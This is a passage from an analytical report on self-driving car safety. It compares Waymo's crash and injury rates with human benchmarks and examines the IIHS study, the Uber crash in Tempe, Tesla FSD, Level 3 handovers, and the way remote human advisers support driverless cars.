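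The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, and the human total includes both cars' miles. A collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure makes the company look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

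The injury reduction has stayed almost the same as the software has changed. It was 82% at 170 million miles, according to an earlier Waymo update, and still 82% at 220 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026). These are running totals, which could hide a recent decline, but the March and June totals can be used to calculate the reduction for April to June alone. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the March total as 707 fewer injury crashes. Subtracting the March figures from the June ones leaves about 28 injury crashes in those three months, compared with 162 expected. That is a reduction of roughly 83%, give or take about three points because of rounding. The period included the flood accident and the spring entries into closed freeway lanes.

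### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, also compared automated cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), its study, used the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies testing or operating automated cars. These reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so a raw comparison would be unfair to the companies.

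The researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents after they removed duplicates and updates. They dropped 239 that did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving, and two more with no usable description. All three researchers then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

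They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Waymo had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Its cars had driven 50 million driverless miles by then, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but there were only 14 of them.

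| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin data, since human drivers would also have had about two crashes over the same distance. The overall human crash rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most, while a third of Waymo's miles were in San Francisco. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction in crash rate from 68% to 67%.

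In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was just 35% lower. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which mostly stayed within the city, with drivers across a region that includes Oakland and many suburbs. If the suburbs are easier to drive in, this comparison understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo's own benchmark favors the company much more, assuming 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than five times the institute's 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47, and most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's benchmark better reflects where its cars drive but relies on more modelling. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be 47% lower than the institute's figure.

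The study's main weakness is its reliance on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 driverless crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372 of its reported driverless crashes, its rate would have been 83% above the human one. The higher rate is not a serious estimate, because people don't report about half of their own crashes. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded at least 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

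As a check, the researchers looked at whether police had been involved. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, which the researchers take as a sign that their count was conservative. But these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Police may attend a minor robotaxi crash that two human drivers would have settled between themselves, so the police figures don't show that the count was either too low or conservative.

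The Waymo and human crashes happened on somewhat different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. None of Waymo's happened where it was above 45 mph. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for either group, so the study couldn't adjust for this. Its data also end in 2024, before Waymo drove most of its miles. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but said the federal data are too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

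### Deaths

Driverless Waymos had been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and Waymo was not at fault in any of them, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). In two of them, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. One of these is probably the September 2025 crash described in *Data* (2026), an Arizona newspaper article. In that crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the path of a car, whose driver fled. The third collision appears to be the Dallas crash in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). It happened in August, after the period covered by Waymo's published data, so that period includes at most two of the deaths.

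Human drivers in the institute's study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the usual death rate because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, it would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The human figure also comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

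Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash, because it included only crashes that people had already had.

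### The child in Santa Monica

In the most closely studied injury case, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Federal regulators first said she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board later found from video that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

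The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo's model predicts a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

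Waymo's model assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph, so it measures only how well the car reacted once it could see the child. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another depends on the difference between their squares, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is just under 16². A car that started braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her, and a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might well have been going slower than that. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children nearby, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*.

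### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese operators

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS says the other companies in its study do not, which makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. By the end of 2024, Zoox had ten crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, and Cruise had 50, of which 41 were in driverless operation. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation. Without mileage, these totals can't show which company's cars were safest.

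Cruise also had one of the worst known incidents. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a safety driver, so it was not driverless.

Tesla's total of 10 million robotaxi miles may include miles with a human supervisor. Even if all of them were driverless and nobody had been seriously hurt, the 3/N rule would only show that the rate was below 0.3 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21, so that record would not yet prove that Tesla matches them. Injuries of any kind would be more informative, because human drivers would be expected to have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, based on the same benchmark. Tesla says its driverless taxis have *caused* no injuries,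 but this can't be compared with Waymo's 183 crashes, which include those that others caused.

The American reports don't cover robotaxis in China. Comparing those robotaxis fairly with human drivers would require the operators' driverless mileage, crash counts with a known reporting threshold, and a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's results can't be used to judge the Chinese operators, because each company has its own software and sensors and chooses its own roads.

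### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's data and the institute's study both exclude freeway driving, for human drivers as well as driverless cars. The comparison is therefore fair for the roads it covers, but it is not evidence about driving at 65 mph. That gap matters less while Waymo's freeway service is suspended, and will matter again when the company asks to resume it.

Critics also point out that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, with better brakes and airbags. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested whether this explains Waymo's lower rate of injury claims, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the newer cars explain very little of the gap.

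About half of the Waymos in the institute's crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because nobody was inside to be hurt. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% involved no known injury, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But empty cars can't explain why the rate of crashes with airbag deployments is also 82% lower, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The data come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, but the company must by law report these crashes to NHTSA, and outsiders can download the list and check it. The institute's researchers made their own judgements and also found a large reduction. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage, but the company would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers.

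The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it misses others that the car may have helped cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past, but the next driver swerved round the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo in that account, so the crash would not count under the company's rule. Police data also leave out human-driven cars that were not touched, but the rule benefits a car that tends to stop in odd places more than it benefits most drivers.

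The rule can also work against Waymo. According to the company, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian in July 2026, swerved across the road and struck a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). The crash left a woman critically injured and should count as one of Waymo's serious crashes once the data cover July. In Miami Beach the same month, a turning car hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The federal report, quoted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026), lists this as a Waymo crash with serious injuries.

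The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a sober, attentive person.

### How a safer driver can still fail badly

Waymo's advantage is greater at intersections, where its cars have very few injury crashes with other vehicles, than in front-to-back crashes. Its cars have about half as many front-to-back crashes as expected, and these now make up 48% of its injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo did contribute, it had nearly always been too cautious, for example by stopping where other drivers didn't expect it to.

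People at the scene may disagree about whether a stop was reasonable. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo. According to Westword, both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. The citation settles the legal question, but judging by the front-to-back crash figures, stopping more predictably may be one of the most useful improvements Waymo could make.

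A much worse weakness could go unnoticed in the totals. Suppose that 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in some unusual situation where its cars had ten times as many injury crashes as the average human driver. Over those 271,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have about ten injury crashes, compared with about one for human drivers. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to about 193, and its reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

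Crash records miss some failures because they end without a crash. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus with its stop arms out, as did five other vehicles, and nobody was hurt. The records also leave out Waymos that drive into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. The recalls don't contradict the low crash rate, and a regulator could reasonably allow the service because its crash rate is low but ban it from certain roads because of the recalls.

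### The record includes the remote helpers

In the Austin case, the car had stopped for the bus and sent a remote adviser a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The adviser wrongly answered no. After the Santa Monica crash, a remote adviser called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason the company has been able to expand safely.

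All the crash rates above therefore measure the car together with its remote helpers. They are strong evidence that Waymo doesn't need a person in the driver's seat on city streets, but they can't show how often the cars would crash if nobody answered their requests. The federal data help little here because they list Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator, even though the company uses remote advisers, and put remote driving and remote assistance in the same category for Cruise. To separate the car's contribution from the helpers', researchers would need to know how often the cars asked for help, what they asked, and what they would have done without an answer.

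## A human in the driver's seat as backup

The most direct way to back up an uneven AI driver is to seat someone behind the wheel who can take over at once. Three groups do this job. Owners supervise Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which has 1.7 million paying customers, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). Level 3 users take the wheel only when the car alerts them to. Safety drivers do the job for a living, so their employers can train and monitor them.

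### The combined failure rate

Suppose that a "failure" is any mistake that will cause a crash unless somebody steps in. Then

combined failure rate = system's failure rate × chance that the human misses the failure

A good supervisor can make a mediocre system a hundred times safer. If the system fails once per 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures, the car crashes once per million miles.

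Supervisors tend to become more likely to miss a problem as the system improves. If a system needs help once every 10,000 miles, a supervisor travelling at 30 mph waits about 333 hours between problems, which is 11 months for someone who drives an hour a day. After months without a problem, few people will be as alert as they were in the first week. The table uses invented miss rates to show what could happen.

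| System fails once in | Wait between failures at 30 mph | Failures the human misses | Car crashes once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 33 hours | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 333 hours | 5% | 200,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 3,333 hours | 60% | 167,000 miles |

The first tenfold improvement in the system only doubles the distance between crashes. A second tenfold improvement makes crashes slightly more frequent, because the human supervisor becomes twelve times as likely to miss a failure.

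### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that better automation makes the human's job harder goes back to the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to an operator. The leftover tasks are often the hardest, and the operator gets little practice at them because the machine does the routine work. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal.

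Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That limit may not apply directly to drivers, since traffic changes all the time, but the system failures a supervisor watches for may be months apart.

Bainbridge's remedy was an automatic alarm, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. An alarm also helps only if there is time to respond. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Many driving emergencies develop within a few seconds. For plant failures that fast, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

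### How quickly people take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers from car to human. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeovers. A car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in that time. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the urgency, the traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand. In another set of 1,143 cases, reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

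The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Giving everyone more time helps up to a point, but Liang and colleagues found that very early requests can make things worse, since drivers may treat them as false alarms. Results from simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. People in experiments also usually expect a request before the session ends, so an owner who has gone months without one would probably take longer than the published times.

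In road data, drivers who had to notice a problem themselves were often watching closely enough to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly in cars with the manufacturer's own Level 2 system. They studied 6,206 in which the driver was not simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases.

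The danger often kept growing after people took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead at handover. Wang and Zhou calculated the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, that time fell to a lower minimum in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time left reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. So even after a supervisor reacts, the braking needs another second or so to take effect. These results don't show that the handovers caused the danger, because people tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse.

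The recordings include only failures that ended in a takeover, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate in the formula. Many of the drivers volunteered their recordings, and these drivers may be more attentive than most.

A car's warning may come too late to help an inattentive driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One signaled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. Drivers take about five times that long, on average, to take over.

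### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one safety driver aboard. The account below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
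|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | It switched back to "other" and planned to steer round her |
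| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| About 1 | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

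Uber had removed several other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

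The one-second pause was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. It travelled about 19 metres in that second. Even afterwards, the software would not brake hard if that could only soften a crash, not prevent it. A rough calculation, which ignores the time brakes take to build up force, suggests that braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph and the impact energy by about four-fifths.

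That left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop checking a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber rarely reviewed the videos of its safety drivers, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 who had broken its phone rule. It also let safety drivers drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, but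 fatigue doesn't explain this crash, since she was already looking down for long periods within the first 20 minutes.

About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cruise was using two, as Fortune (2019) reported.

### What trained safety drivers have achieved

The same investigation contains some of the best evidence for safety drivers. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving, starting in September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other the safety driver hit a parked car while swerving away from an oncoming vehicle. That is a good record for software that could not predict a jaywalker's path, and the safety drivers presumably deserve much of the credit. The insurance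 institute's study of 2021 to 2024 found 25 crashes worth reporting in which a Waymo was driving itself under the supervision of a person aboard, and nine for Cruise. These counts are also small for years of testing, although calculating a failure rate would require the supervised mileage.

People can also handle situations that nobody prepared them for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human behaviour is an asset that engineers' solutions depend on, though engineers too often treat it as a flaw. One example is the motorist who was confused by a police traffic break but stayed behind the patrol cars.

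After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's automatic braking on and tested at no more than 25 mph. A second person helps most if the two don't rely on each other. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because each trusts the other to watch, both miss 5.5%. When Uber had previously used two people per car, the second also had a laptop to operate, so the car did not have two full-time watchers.

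Cameras that track a driver's eyes can detect phone use, which would have been enough to catch the driver's inattention in Tempe. They are worse at detecting a wandering mind. Bainbridge noted that plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can look at the road without noticing what is happening on it.

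### Tesla's onboard monitors

Tesla also used human monitors in its robotaxis, and still does in California. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla's total of more than 10 million miles by December therefore probably includes a large share with a monitor on board.

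Those supervised miles, like Waymo's miles with remote helpers, reflect the performance of the software and the people together, so a clean record could simply mean that the monitors caught nearly all of the software's mistakes. A company can estimate what the software would have done alone by replaying each intervention in a simulator.

The unsupervised miles are better evidence, and 2 million of them are enough for a first comparison of injury crash rates. Human drivers would have had seven or eight injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. If Tesla's cars had been in none, regardless of fault, we could be 95% confident that their rate was below 1.5 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. But Tesla's robotaxis mostly drive on slower streets, so the benchmark would first need to be adjusted for that.

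### Owners as supervisors

In its North American safety report, Tesla counts one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla bases its advertised figure of "9x safer than a human" on this comparison. A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on, which have one major collision per 2.0 million miles, reducing FSD's advantage to about threefold. Even that may overstate the advantage, because owners choose when to engage FSD and may do so on easier roads.

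These figures suggest that the car and its owner drive quite safely together, but they provide very little evidence of how safely the car would drive alone. If owners catch 99% of dangerous failures, FSD by itself would have a major collision every 60,000 miles. If they catch half, it would have one every 3 million miles. The record fits either case, so it can't show whether the owner could safely stop watching.

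Federal investigations show that owners miss some failures. In October 2025, NHTSA opened one into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. A Level 2 driver is not supposed to need a warning, so these drivers may have been treating the car as if it were Level 3.

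A separate investigation of more than 3.2 million Teslas concerns fog, glare and dust. NHTSA has evidence that the cars can fail to detect poor camera visibility, and that some drivers got no timely warning before a crash (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). The agency has since escalated the case to the stage for defects it thinks may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In November 2026, federal filings added three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, was reported as engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. These cases can't show what share of the system's failures owners miss, because that would also require a count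 of the failures they caught.

The newest version of FSD will test the formula on a large scale. Tesla says that version 15, which began rolling out in November 2026, needs "critical interventions" 25 times less often than before, though it has not defined the term. Even if that is right, the gain would disappear if owners became 25 times as likely to miss a failure, for example if their miss rate rose from 2% to 50%. Tesla has nevertheless made its driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving modes, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*.

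Some regulators have been more cautious. When the Netherlands approved the system in April 2026, its vehicle authority stressed that the driver stays responsible. The authority later approved a new name for the system in newer cars, Tesla Assisted Driving. It also approved a cut, from 50% to 10%, in how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car to go.

### Level 3 in late 2026

This backup fails if a Level 3 car never asks for help or if the user responds too late. If the system detects 99% of its failures and the user responds too late to 1% of requests, the overall miss rate is

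0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 2%

If the system detects only 90% of the situations it can't handle, at least 10% will be missed, however quickly the user reacts. Level 3 therefore depends mostly on how well the car detects these situations, which neural networks do badly.

Carmakers dealt with this by limiting Level 3 to easy conditions. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. The American version worked only in daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada, and cost $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. A car travels 45 metres during an average takeover at 60 km/h, and 98 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed that international rules now allow for Level 3.

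Few buyers wanted a feature with so many restrictions. Stellantis shelved its version in 2025, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026, and BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) cites high costs, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while a Level 3 system is driving as reasons. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* adds the difficulty of keeping the car safe for several seconds while the human gets ready to take over.

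The two companies retreated mainly for commercial reasons, and their retreat doesn't show that handovers caused crashes. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no launch date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Both companies are selling more capable Level 2 systems, which work on more roads but again require the driver to watch constantly.

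### When a person in the seat adds safety

The formula leaves out crashes that the supervisor causes, but a supervisor makes the car safer only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. After a fatal crash in Texas in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said he had passed out (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

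Suppose a supervisor causes one crash per million miles. If the system fails 100 times per million miles and the supervisor catches 90% of the failures, crashes fall from 100 to 11 per million miles. If the system fails only once per 5 million miles and the supervisor catches half of the failures, crashes rise from 0.2 to 1.1 per million miles. These figures are invented, but at some level of reliability a supervisor causes more crashes than they prevent, unless the company limits what they can override.

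This kind of backup therefore helps most while a system is still immature and fails often enough to keep people alert. The person needs to clearly see the problem developing and have at least two or three seconds to act. They should have no other task and take breaks far more often than Uber required, and someone has to check that they are watching. A company can arrange this for a few hundred employees, but hardly for 1.7 million car owners. When a danger appears only a second before impact, automatic braking is a better backup than any person.

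## Remote human help for driverless cars

The people who back up a driverless car either work in distant offices or travel to the car by road. Much of what the public knows about the office staff comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating them. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its office staff may also drive the cars.

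### How one request works

Suppose a Waymo reaches roadworks where somebody has knocked over a few cones, and its software can't tell which of two lanes is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's letter to Markey describe roughly these steps:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. Its software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and may slow down or stop.
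2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free adviser who is certified to answer that type. Until then, the adviser was not watching this car.
3. The adviser looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what happened earlier.
4. The adviser replies by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposing a path.
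5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
6. The adviser goes back to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

Waymo says that remote staff answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. In one of the company's examples, the software waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether the car is clean. Waymo also says that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. For example, the vehicle ahead might drive through traffic cones and show which lane is open.

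Other companies divide the work differently. A Motional car sends its own plan along with the question, and the adviser approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's advisers can approve manoeuvres that the car isn't normally permitted to make. This is riskier than telling the car a fact about some cones, because it removes a restriction that engineers added for safety. The software's own check in step 5 therefore matters more.

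*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) argues that remote help is ordinary good design. Taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers when they are unsure, and a car that never asked for help would have to freeze or guess. This is a good answer to the charge that remote advice proves the cars can't drive, but it assumes that the car can detect its own uncertainty, which is one of the things neural networks do worst.

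### Remote driving at up to 10 mph

Tesla's remote staff start with similar tools. They can talk to the passenger, change the route, restart the car's systems or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, if everything else fails, an operator may take direct control once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for the police or a Tesla employee.

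Delay matters much more when an operator drives the car remotely than when the operator only gives it advice. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, the car responds to a scene that is half a second old, before counting the operator's reaction time. At 10 mph, the car travels about 2.2 metres in that half second. Tesla did not disclose its actual delay.

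The speed cap does more to limit the damage from a mistake than to prevent the mistake. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. Tesla's robotaxis crashed at least twice in Austin while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. Tesla hasn't said how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

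Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But if a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide have operators who can drive the cars remotely, according to Miller.

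### How many advisers there are

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote advisers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take about 210 people a day with the nine-hour shifts Waymo describes, though some news reports treated 70 as the whole workforce. The fleet figure includes cars that were charging or parked, so each adviser served fewer than 43 working cars.

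These numbers set an upper limit on how much human attention the cars can have received. Seventy advisers on duty at all times provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. Even if the advisers worked without pause, they could have attended to each car for only about one minute in every 17 of driving. Divided among 400,000 weekly rides, their time is at most 106 seconds per ride.

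This shows that people in an office aren't secretly driving Waymo's cars. The cars may still need their help, though, because a car may be unable to continue without a five-second answer from one of them.

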